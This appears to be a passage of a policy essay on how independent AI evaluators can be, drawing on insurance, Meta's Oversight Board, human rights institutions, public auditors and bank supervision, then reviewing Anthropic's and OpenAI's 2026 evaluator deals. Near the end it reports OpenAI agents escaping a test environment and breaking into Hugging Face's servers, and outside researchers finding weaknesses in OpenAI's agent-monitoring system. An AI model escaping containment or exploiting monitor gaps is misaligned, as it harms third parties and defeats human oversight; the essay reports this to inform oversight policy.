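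The accounting board's own independence has proved fragile. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected its members from removal without good cause, and in 2021 the SEC removed its chair. An American supervisor of AI auditors could face the same problem even if its funding were secure.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would give the overseer a financial stake in its judgments. Under AI Frontiers' proposal, the law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to assess how dangerous a developer's models are before setting a price, and could demand better safeguards as a condition of cover. If it was too lenient, it would pay for the mistake out of its own capital.

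In a hypothetical case, a developer pays a verifier and an insurer $5 million a year each, and the insurer provides $1 billion of cover. If the developer's model causes a disaster, the verifier loses its future fees and perhaps its licence, while the insurer loses $1 billion. The insurer therefore has much more reason to check the model closely.

But the discipline weakens when disasters are rare. A premium of $5 million on $1 billion of cover is reasonable, ignoring costs, if the chance of a full claim is 0.5% a year. If the real chance is 2%, the insurer is charging a quarter of what it should, but it still has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses throughout and undercut a more careful competitor. The insurer also has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond its $1 billion limit, and the worst accidents people fear from AI would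 far exceed that. A government would also need to supervise the insurers' capital and pricing.

Insurers would also need a way to measure the risk. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment on which to base a price, and that licensed verifiers would provide one. An insurer would want an accurate assessment and could hire the verifier itself, so the developer would not make that choice. Insurance is therefore better seen as a way to pay for verification than as a replacement for it.

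### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also voluntarily give up some control over its overseer. Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals about what its social networks remove or leave up. According to the Oversight Board (2026), the board has 20 members, its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta must respond to its broader recommendations.

Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which it set up with $130 million for the first six years. The company cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision. The trust's legal entity, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a contract. These arrangements use private law rather than a constitution to give members two of the protections that the Mexico Declaration recommends for public auditors.

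In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) advise AI companies to create similar bodies. They recommend irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. They also say the company should have to respond publicly to binding decisions and advice. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board, but note that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. Their colleague Suzanne Nossel, in *Just Security*, criticises Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models because it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

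Yoshino and Lemos report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record, but the board did the counting, and the figure doesn't show how much Meta gave up by adopting them.

Meta's Oversight Board has no power over decisions outside its remit. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without consulting the board, and a coalition of campaign groups called on the members to resign. A similar body at an AI company might rule on individual complaints about a model but have no say over whether the company trains the next one.

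The trust also needs more money periodically, and the Oversight Board has thanked Meta for providing it. Meta cannot reclaim what it has paid, but nothing obliges it to be generous when the money runs low. Some AI companies have privately shown interest in using the board, but Meta has so far declined to let it take on their work, according to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. New clients would make the board less dependent on Meta.

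### Who can dismiss the overseer, and who pays

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (*Who Can Say No?*, October 2026) proposed testing independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They apply this test to evaluators embedded in AI companies. Amodei had compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. An evaluator with only a desk at the company and a right to publish has neither that protection nor the power to give orders.

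Their alternative is a team inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund, that could stop any action on a short, published list, such as a very large training run. It could begin by contract, though they think it would need legislation to last. The test is useful because outsiders can usually apply it by reading a contract or statute, without judging anyone's character. Its results differ widely across the arrangements described so far.

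| Overseer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act as introduced | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The developer can apparently switch; the government can revoke the licence |
| Verifier under Kalkar and colleagues' plan | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | The administrator, or the body that grants its status |
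| Auditor of a US listed company | The company's audit committee | The company | The company; the accounting board can bar the firm |
| Compulsory insurer | The developer | The developer | The developer, if another insurer will cover it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board, with its trustees | Meta, through a trust | Only with the trustees' consent |
| Auditor in the Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | Not the plant |

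The FRONTIER Act's detailed rules still leave a gap in verifiers' financial independence. The Act forbids fees that depend on a verifier's findings, but a developer could pay the full fee for a harsh report and then choose another verifier. The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest could close this gap by requiring fixed terms for verifiers, or official approval before a developer changes verifiers.

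### Capture, ageing rules and small markets

Independent money would not remove every source of sympathy between evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, training and ideas about risk, and so may overlook the same things. A fund can bring in people from other fields, but they would need time to become experts on frontier models.

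A fund or licensing office could also come under pressure. An evaluator that loses one developer's business can look for another developer, but one that offends the only fund has no other funder to turn to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, so verifiers might become independent of the companies but dependent on the executive. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. It would be sensible for those reports to cover independence from the government too.

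David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a different complaint about capture when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by applying its most expensive duties only to the largest developers, but a small company with a dangerous model then gets much less scrutiny.

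Critics also worry that a statute will go out of date. Fathom answers that the bill doesn't prescribe a testing method and lets competing verifiers improve theirs. The Under Secretary would also have to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. This is a good answer on methods. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law until Congress acts.

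The small number of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many firms could measure soot. If only three evaluators can assess a frontier model's cyber abilities, random assignment would make little difference, and revoking one licence could leave a developer without a verifier. Freedman and Hadfield reply that evaluators, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that a legal duty would create demand for more. The bill also lets verifiers hire specialist subcontractors. But its duty to use a verifier begins only a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client, so a slow start in the market would delay the duty.

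## What older declarations achieved

Most of the binding duties and pooled funds proposed for AI oversight have no track record yet, and even the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. But declarations about the independence of other public bodies have existed for decades, and researchers have measured some of what followed from them.

A declaration usually changes little unless a country writes it into law and officials obey that law. The best evidence on how declarations get into law concerns the Paris Principles, a UN text about human rights institutions. The evidence on what officials do afterwards comes from several surveys of public auditors, for whom INTOSAI wrote the Lima and Mexico Declarations.

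### Firm and flexible wording in the Paris Principles

A national human rights institution is a public body that a state creates to promote and protect human rights. Most can take complaints from individuals, and many comment on draft laws. The Paris Principles set out how a country should design such an institution, partly so that the government cannot control it. A UN workshop in Paris produced them in 1991, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 1993. Like the Mexico Declaration, they create no legal duty.

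About twenty countries had a national human rights institution before 1990, and more than a hundred had one by the mid-2010s. The Paris Principles may not have caused this increase, because the end of the Cold War had made human rights more prominent and many countries might have acted anyway. Linos and Pegram (2016) addressed this problem in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* by comparing the Principles' clauses with one another. If the Principles had no influence, the wording of a clause should not affect how often countries followed it.

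One study recorded which of 22 features each of 107 countries gave its institution at the start. Clauses counted as firm if they were precise and had no options or conditions, and as flexible if they were vague, optional or conditional. Most firm clauses use "shall" and most flexible ones use "may". Another legal scholar sorted the features again and put 21 of the 22 in the same groups. Five features do not appear in the Principles because the workshop ran out of time to discuss them.

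| Wording | Features |
|---|---|
| Firm (8) | Broad human rights mandate; basis in a constitution or statute; power to open investigations; members from civil society; work to bring national law into line with international law; education; advice on legislation; contact with international organisations |
| Flexible (9) | No government representatives; members not chosen by the executive; long terms; possible reappointment; individual complaints; power to enforce decisions; power to refer complaints; power to compel evidence; annual report |
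| Left out (5) | Immunity from prosecution; no dismissal without cause; power to submit briefs to courts; oversight of prisons; a single head |

Institutions that countries created after the workshop had a 74% chance of including a feature that was firmly worded in the Principles, and a 55% chance of including one that was not mentioned. Flexible wording made no measurable difference compared with omission. The gap between firm wording and omission was much wider in authoritarian states (81% against 42%) than in democracies (73% against 60%).

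Linos and Pegram also compared these newer institutions with those that already existed in 1991. The next table gives the estimated chance that an institution in an otherwise average country had a given feature, before and after the workshop.

| Wording | All countries | Democracies | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65% → 78% | 65% → 76% | 65% → 81% |
| Flexible | 65% → 58% | 65% → 64% | 64% → 44% |

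The fall from 64% to 44% is the most worrying result in the study because it suggests that a flexible clause may do harm. Linos and Pegram's explanation is that a government that wants credit for its human rights record but fears a powerful monitor puts its effort into the clauses it could be caught breaking. If a treaty requires a state to destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical weapon and it destroys 500, everyone can see the breach. If the treaty requires it to destroy "substantial quantities", the state can argue that 500 tons is enough. A government that has satisfied all the firm clauses can do less on the flexible ones and still claim to follow the text.

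This part of the evidence is fairly thin, however. Linos and Pegram call the comparison tentative because it is between different countries, and their sample sizes imply that only nine of the authoritarian states had an institution before the workshop. The finding that firm wording outperforms flexible wording is stronger, because it also holds when they compare features within a single country's institution.

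Chile's debate shows how politicians can use a flexible clause to justify leaving out a power. Most human rights institutions in Latin America are ombudsmen, single officials whose main job is to investigate individual complaints. When Chile created its institution in 2009, it followed the Paris model instead and included features that the Paris Principles word firmly but that had been rare in the region, such as members from civil society. But it left out the power to take individual complaints. A minister, Antonio Viera-Gallo, defended the omission by pointing out that the Principles did not make this power indispensable. The UN human rights representative for Latin America objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in the region without it. Campaigners ended up arguing against strict use of the Principles, because regional custom included the power to take complaints.

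### Why the drafting history matters

It is usually very hard to show that the wording of an agreement changed anyone's behaviour. Governments may accept firm wording only where they already plan to comply, which would make it look effective even if it did nothing. Negotiators may also insist on firm wording where they expect the most trouble, which would make it look less effective than it is. Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on International Principles for Anticorrution Agencies* (2015) noted this second bias in discussing a draft of the study.

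The Paris workshop largely avoided both problems by accident. Its purpose was only to encourage existing institutions and help them cooperate, so many governments did not attend. Fifty people from 35 countries spent most of three days describing how their own institutions worked. Meanwhile, representatives of four institutions, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately drafted a text. It appeared on the last day, and the meeting adopted it without debate. The General Assembly later endorsed it unchanged and without a vote, and some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

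Governments therefore had almost no chance to soften the clauses they disliked. The drafters' ignorance of other ombudsman offices seems to have shaped the text more than politics did. Few Latin American ombudsmen were present, and features typical of their offices tended to be put in flexible clauses or left out. One person close to the drafting recalled that the group had no Google and had never heard of Spain's ombudsman.

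Linos and Pegram checked whether the firmly worded clauses were simply easier to implement. Before the workshop, institutions had on average 63% of the features that later received firm wording and 64% of those that received flexible wording. According to the minutes, the two groups were about equally controversial. Experts surveyed more than twenty years after the workshop rated them almost equally difficult to implement (2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale), but rated the firm group somewhat more important. The Principles may have shaped the experts' opinions by then.

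Some of the difference between the firm and flexible groups may come from what the clauses asked for rather than how they were worded. Most of the features that protect an institution's members from the government are in the flexible group or missing altogether, while the firm group contains several tasks, such as education, that a government might tolerate more easily. Experts rated protection from dismissal without cause at 4.7 out of 5 for importance and only 1.9 for difficulty, but a government that wants to be rid of a critic will not welcome that protection, however easy it is to implement. However, Linos and Pegram found that nearly every firmly worded feature that had room to become more common did so, including some that limit a government's freedom.

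Firm wording may also deter some countries from creating an institution. The study covers only countries that created one, and tentative evidence suggests that Pakistan, Iran and China might have done so sooner under a softer text. For most of the other countries without one, civil war or dictatorship was the more likely obstacle. This supports the case for broad principles as a way to secure agreement, but only slightly, because a body that a government accepts only because it lacks safeguards may not be worth much.

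### How peers grade the institutions

Unlike the Mexico Declaration, the Paris Principles also have a procedure for grading institutions against the text. Linos and Pegram suspect that grading helped the firm clauses spread, because institutions with all the firmly recommended features received an A. If so, precise wording was only part of the cause, and the same wording might have had less effect if nobody had checked institutions against it.

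The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), the institutions' own association, awards the grades. The members of its accreditation committee come from other such institutions in Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. According to The Standard's *KNCHR retains top global human rights accreditation ahead of 2027 polls*, reviews take place every five years, and an A means full compliance with the Principles and a B partial. Kenya's commission kept its A in November 2026. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with an A.

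The grade has modest consequences. An institution with an A can speak at the UN Human Rights Council and before the bodies that monitor human rights treaties, and it can vote and hold office in the alliance. One with a B can attend the alliance's meetings but cannot vote (The New Indian Express, *Understanding deferral of global recognition to India's human rights watchdog*). Linos and Pegram know of no foreign aid or loans that depended directly on a good grade. They think grades mainly help campaigners, because a single letter is easy to publicise.

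A United Nations report describes some of the procedure's safeguards. The committee makes specific recommendations even to institutions that receive an A. The alliance publishes these recommendations, and an institution can appeal. The committee can also postpone a decision or open a special review before the five years are up. After one such review in October 2025, it recommended a B for Iraq's commission, according to MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025). Institutions in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela lost their A between 2007 and 2015.

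India's National Human Rights Commission first received an A in 1999. The committee formally raised concerns in 2011, postponed its decision in 2016, and renewed the A in 2017 after the commission promised to seek changes to its founding law. The committee postponed the next decision in 2023 and again in 2024, then recommended a downgrade to B in March 2025. Its concerns included police officers' involvement in the commission's investigations, the government's ability to appoint a senior civil servant as secretary general, and how members were selected, as The Wire's *India's National Human Rights Commission Faces Historic Downgrade* reported.

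The commission called these grounds "wholly unjustifiable, unreasonable, unsustainable and arbitrary" and challenged the recommendation, according to The Wire's *NHRC India's Downgrade in Geneva Will Be a Humiliation*. Its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe supported the challenge, as campaign groups noted in Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau Must Uphold SCA's Downgrade Recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025). The alliance rejected the challenge in December 2025 and moved the final review from spring 2026 to November, according to Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026). In early December, an Indian judge, Ujjal Bhuyan, referred to the commission's "international downgrading", according to Shrivastava's *International Downgrading Of NHRC Shows Downslide Of Indian Human Rights Protection Framework* (2026). The phrase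 could refer to either the 2025 recommendation or a decision at the November session.

The alliance was willing to rule against India's commission, even though India is a very large country and the commission's chair sits on the alliance's governing bureau. But fourteen years passed between the first formal concern and a recommended downgrade, and in that time the commission won another A by promising reform. The campaigners' letter *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) criticizes the commission for still relying on seconded police, although the committee has advised it since 2017 to broaden its investigative staff. The letter also describes suggestions by the commission's chair to "overhaul" the Paris Principles and replace the alliance as the grading body. Repeated criticism from peers seems to have changed little in India, though no one can say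 what the commission would have been like without it.

The grade also counts against the institution even when the government is partly at fault. The Indian commission can choose which abuses to investigate, and its critics blame it for avoiding many of them, but it does not write its own founding law.

### Whether safeguards on paper make a difference

The 2016 study mostly covers the design of institutions rather than their conduct. In the expert survey, 36 people with long experience of these institutions also rated their effectiveness, and gave higher ratings to those with more of the 22 features. This was also true among authoritarian states.

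Linos and Pegram's *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) uses statistics and case studies to show that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and those in transition. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support. This is one of the powers that the Paris Principles only weakly recommended and Chile left out. The drafters therefore used at least some of their firm wording on the wrong things, and many governments followed them closely.

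Safeguards may correlate with effectiveness only because a government that wants an effective institution will both give it strong safeguards and leave it alone. Finding the same pattern among authoritarian governments makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since some of them are much more tolerant than others. Expert ratings may also be biased, because an expert who knows that an institution is well designed may assume that it works well.

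### Public auditors since the Mexico Declaration

There is much more information about practice for public auditors. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) brings together the main surveys. One, the World Bank's 2021 independence index, covered 118 countries. Only 22 fully met its criteria on the auditor's freedom to manage staff. In most of the 118, the government's budget office had to approve the auditor's budget.

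The other is a stocktaking that IDI carries out every three years. The 2023 edition drew on a survey of 166 audit institutions, whose independence scores averaged 73 out of 100. That was one point lower than in 2020 among institutions that answered both times, and the third decline in a row.

| Measure | Earlier | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with full access to information | 70% (2017) | 44% or 46% (OECD/IDI give both) |
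| Score for the legal framework | 68 (2020) | 66 |
| Institutions that can appeal to a supreme court or equivalent against interference | 39% (2020) | 43% |
| Severe interference in the choice of audits | 15% (2020) | 15% |
| Average share of audit reports published | 77% (2020) | 69% |

Access has declined the most, and it is also the condition that matters most to AI evaluators. Funding is a persistent problem too. Three quarters of audit institutions have to submit their budget through the finance ministry, and only 20% send it straight to the legislature. Only 41% have full control over spending the money once it is allotted. More than 40% reported interference in the budget process, such as cuts and late payments. The Mexico Declaration opposes executive control over an auditor's money, but more than fifteen years after its adoption, most governments have not followed it on this point.

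Support for the declarations grew between 2011 and 2023, with two General Assembly resolutions, but measured independence fell in the later part of that period. This seems to count against the view that a declaration gradually leads governments to comply. However, the surveys cannot show what effect the declarations had, because every country was subject to the same texts at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Independence might have fallen faster without declarations for auditors to cite.

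The stocktaking also relies mainly on what auditors report about themselves. An auditor who has learned to expect free access may complain about a delay that an earlier auditor would have accepted. Linos and Pegram mention a similar problem with human rights reports. Over time, the people writing them have looked harder for abuses and counted more acts as abuse, which hides some of the progress. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 70% to under half in six years, but it could explain some of it. Auditors may also under-report problems, because the head of an institution that the government controls in practice has good reason to tell a survey that all is well.

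The OECD and IDI studied why formal guarantees of independence so often fail. They distinguish formal factors, which are written in laws, regulations or standards, from informal ones, such as unwritten norms, political incentives and the auditor's reputation. When 50 audit institutions named what interferes with their independence, 57% of the answers were formal factors and 43% were informal. When they named what strengthens it, 58% were informal. Researchers also visited Indonesia, Jamaica, Jordan, Liberia, Morocco and Paraguay to interview auditors and the people who deal with them.

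Reputation seems to be the most important of the informal factors. A government risks more by attacking an auditor whom the public trusts, and according to OECD and IDI, attempts to weaken an auditor's independence often begin with attempts to discredit the institution. The Costa Rican presidency's attacks on the country's comptroller fit this pattern. Auditors also get drawn into doing management's work when ministries do not keep proper accounts or check their own spending, and they then lose some of the distance they need to judge that work.

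The percentages are counts of answers and don't measure how large an effect each factor has. OECD and IDI describe their methods as exploratory and accept that personal opinions and conditions in particular countries affect the results. IDI also exists to support audit institutions, and half of the report's recommendations are for governments and legislatures to treat those institutions better. Still, informal factors came up in countries with very different legal systems, and civil society groups surveyed separately thought legal and informal factors were about equally relevant.

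Declarations can still be useful even though so much depends on informal factors. A text that officials and journalists know well can itself support an unwritten norm against interfering with the auditor. OECD and IDI note that such norms sometimes later become law, and that hostile norms can too. But the evidence suggests that more work remains after a legislature copies the eight principles into a statute.

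### Compliance grades and the soundness of banks

Even an overseer that is independent in practice may not make anyone safer. This is hard to test with auditors or human rights institutions because there is no agreed measure of the result they are meant to produce. Banking has at least a rough measure.

The Basel Core Principles are international standards for banking supervision. They cover how supervisors should license, inspect and correct banks, and require supervisors to have operational independence and adequate resources. Assessors grade how well a country complies, so researchers can compare the grades with the condition of the country's banks.

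Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2010), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk*, did this for more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's risk by its Z-score, which is higher for safer banks. The score is the bank's average return on assets plus its capital as a share of assets, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose a bank earns an average of 1% on its assets, holds capital worth 8% of them, and has returns with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Its Z-score is (1 + 8) / 1.5 = 6, so its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

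They found no robust relationship between the Z-scores of a country's banks and its compliance with the Principles, either overall or on any separate component. They also calculated a Z-score for each country's whole banking system, in case supervision prevents general crises without making individual banks safer, and again found no robust relationship. The journal version, *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (2011), reports the same results.

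This result is sobering for supporters of precise standards as well as for supporters of declarations, because the Basel text is fairly detailed and outsiders check compliance. Possible explanations are that the principles cover the wrong things, that supervisors satisfy the assessors and then act timidly, or that the grades are too crude to capture the differences that matter.

The absence of a relationship also does not prove that supervision has no effect. Countries often reform their supervision after a banking crisis, so good grades and weak banks may occur together even if the reforms help. The Z-score can also mislead, because it is calculated from past returns. A bank that earns steady profits by taking a small chance of an enormous loss looks very safe until the loss occurs. An AI developer with a clean record might be taking a similar risk.

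The Gujarat experiment is more encouraging, since plants cut their pollution under the new audit arrangements, but it tested a narrower question. A grade for compliance with general principles of supervision is much less directly connected to what a bank does on a particular day than those audits were to the plants' pollution.

### How far the record applies to AI

The institutions in these studies are all public, and most of them examine governments. The closest match in AI is a public institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which faces the same problems with budgets, appointments and political pressure. The OECD and IDI expect their findings to apply to other independent public bodies, including regulators, but don't claim that they apply to private evaluators.

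A private evaluator is easier to remove than an auditor general. To remove an auditor general, a government normally has to go through a visible procedure, as happened in Sierra Leone and Cyprus, and foreign colleagues can protest. A developer that dislikes an evaluator can just not invite it back. There may be no dismissal to report, and the evaluator may never learn the reason. But an evaluator with several clients can survive losing one, whereas an auditor general has only one government.

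The finding about firm and flexible wording probably applies best to AI companies, because it depends only on whether outsiders can spot a breach. The December milestones under the White House Accord use both kinds of wording, with a firm deadline for hiring an auditor but a vague requirement that the auditor be independent. Like authoritarian states, companies may want credit for being overseen while preferring a weak overseer. If they respond in the same way, all six will hire an auditor on time but do little to make that auditor independent.

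But such an outcome would not prove much about wording. The companies agreed to the Accord, so they might have accepted firm dates only for things they already planned to do. Linos and Pegram avoided this problem because the governments in their study had little part in the drafting. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would make a better test because developers did not write it, though nobody grades companies against it yet.

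Peer grading would need some changes before it could work for AI. The human rights alliance has well over a hundred members, so it can find reviewers from distant countries with little at stake. AI has too few evaluators for that, and many of them share funders or compete for the same work. The grade should probably also apply to the arrangement between the developer and the evaluator. Otherwise, a developer that refused access would damage only the evaluator's grade. A grade also needs to bring some benefit. Human rights institutions gain the right to speak at the UN, and AI evaluators could gain permission to carry out the audits that a statute requires, though this would make the system much less voluntary.

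Unlike the other cases, banking supervision resembles AI oversight in that public supervisors examine private companies. These supervisors also have powers that no evaluator has under the Accord, such as ordering a bank to change its conduct. If high grades for supervision this strong are not reliably associated with safer banks, a good score on an independence checklist is weak evidence that an AI model is safe.

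Researchers will not be able to repeat the banking study for AI soon, because it needed thousands of banks and an accepted measure of risk, the Z-score. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and no equivalent measure exists for them. For the next few years, researchers could at most count what evaluators asked to see and what developers let them see.

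## Whether a promise of access secures access

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access its own employees have. By the end of November both had turned part of that promise into agreements, with quite different terms.

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise in a 12 September essay that argued for slowing how quickly companies improve their models. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give evaluators similar access. Anthropic described the access as "comparable to an employee's", and Altman called it "employee-like access". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's explanation that evaluators could watch models develop during training,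 follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees.

This sounds more concrete than "adequate" or "necessary" access, but it leaves open which employee the company means. An AI company presumably keeps its most valuable designs from most of its staff, so a recruiter would have less access than a head of research. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published six days after the essay, specified senior risk staff as the comparison.

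### What evaluators had before the pledges

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June from outside the company. OpenAI let METR query the finished model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to some questions from an earlier METR questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

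Britain's government evaluator, the AI Security Institute, also could not properly test the final safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but the public could not verify this.

Access improved over the summer, after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the post noted it, according to the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR (2026)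 also discloses that OpenAI gave feedback beyond redactions, and that METR then made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers therefore know about those changes, though they can't tell how much the changes softened the report.

Six days is a short time for what METR thinks such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out what caused the misbehaviour.

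At the same time, OpenAI was running a separate pilot in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. It ran from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system.

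OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes.

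The pilot was probably useful to OpenAI, which learned about flaws its own staff had missed, but it was less useful to everyone else. Outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws were, because that evidence is in an unpublished report, or whether they still exist, because the only evidence is OpenAI's own statement. A follow-up visit to test the fixes would have required no more disclosure than the pilot. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

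### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. The two companies announced the partnership on 18 September, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly for now, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

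Accenture was an awkward choice. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The Forum's letter, which appeared on the same day as the announcement, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well not depend on Anthropic, but it still has business with Anthropic to lose.

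The more important agreement came on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models). Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

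Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The September promise therefore did not settle the terms, and METR had to negotiate them. It had some advantages because it is well known and covers its own costs.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the third also have access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

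The table applies the same terms to OpenAI's summer pilot and Anthropic's arrangements.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Three weeks | Under way by 15 October; no end date reported | One review of part of a risk report | Investment planned over five years |
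| Systems | Internal code and documentation | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Promised an employee's access; apparently less by mid-October |
| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Not reported | Promised direct conversations |
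| Redaction and publication | Summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Needs approval to publish | More limited than METR's |

The last column shows that Anthropic has fallen somewhat short of its promise. In September, when it introduced Accenture, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. In October it described its partnerships with organizations other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. On paper, Anthropic has largely kept its promise for METR.

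The best evidence of how Anthropic treats inconvenient findings comes from separate work by METR that began before the pledge. METR studied internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish this while preparing to go public, which counts in the company's favour.

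Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Some people, such as David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Publishing the evidence would have let readers check it themselves without having to settle that dispute.

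Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team this small will use most of its capacity keeping up with what employees produce, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. That seems right if METR tries to cover everything, but a team that pursues a few questions properly could still learn a lot.

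### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn much of what they know from its employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with outside assessors. Two of the researchers linked their dismissal to contact with such organisations.

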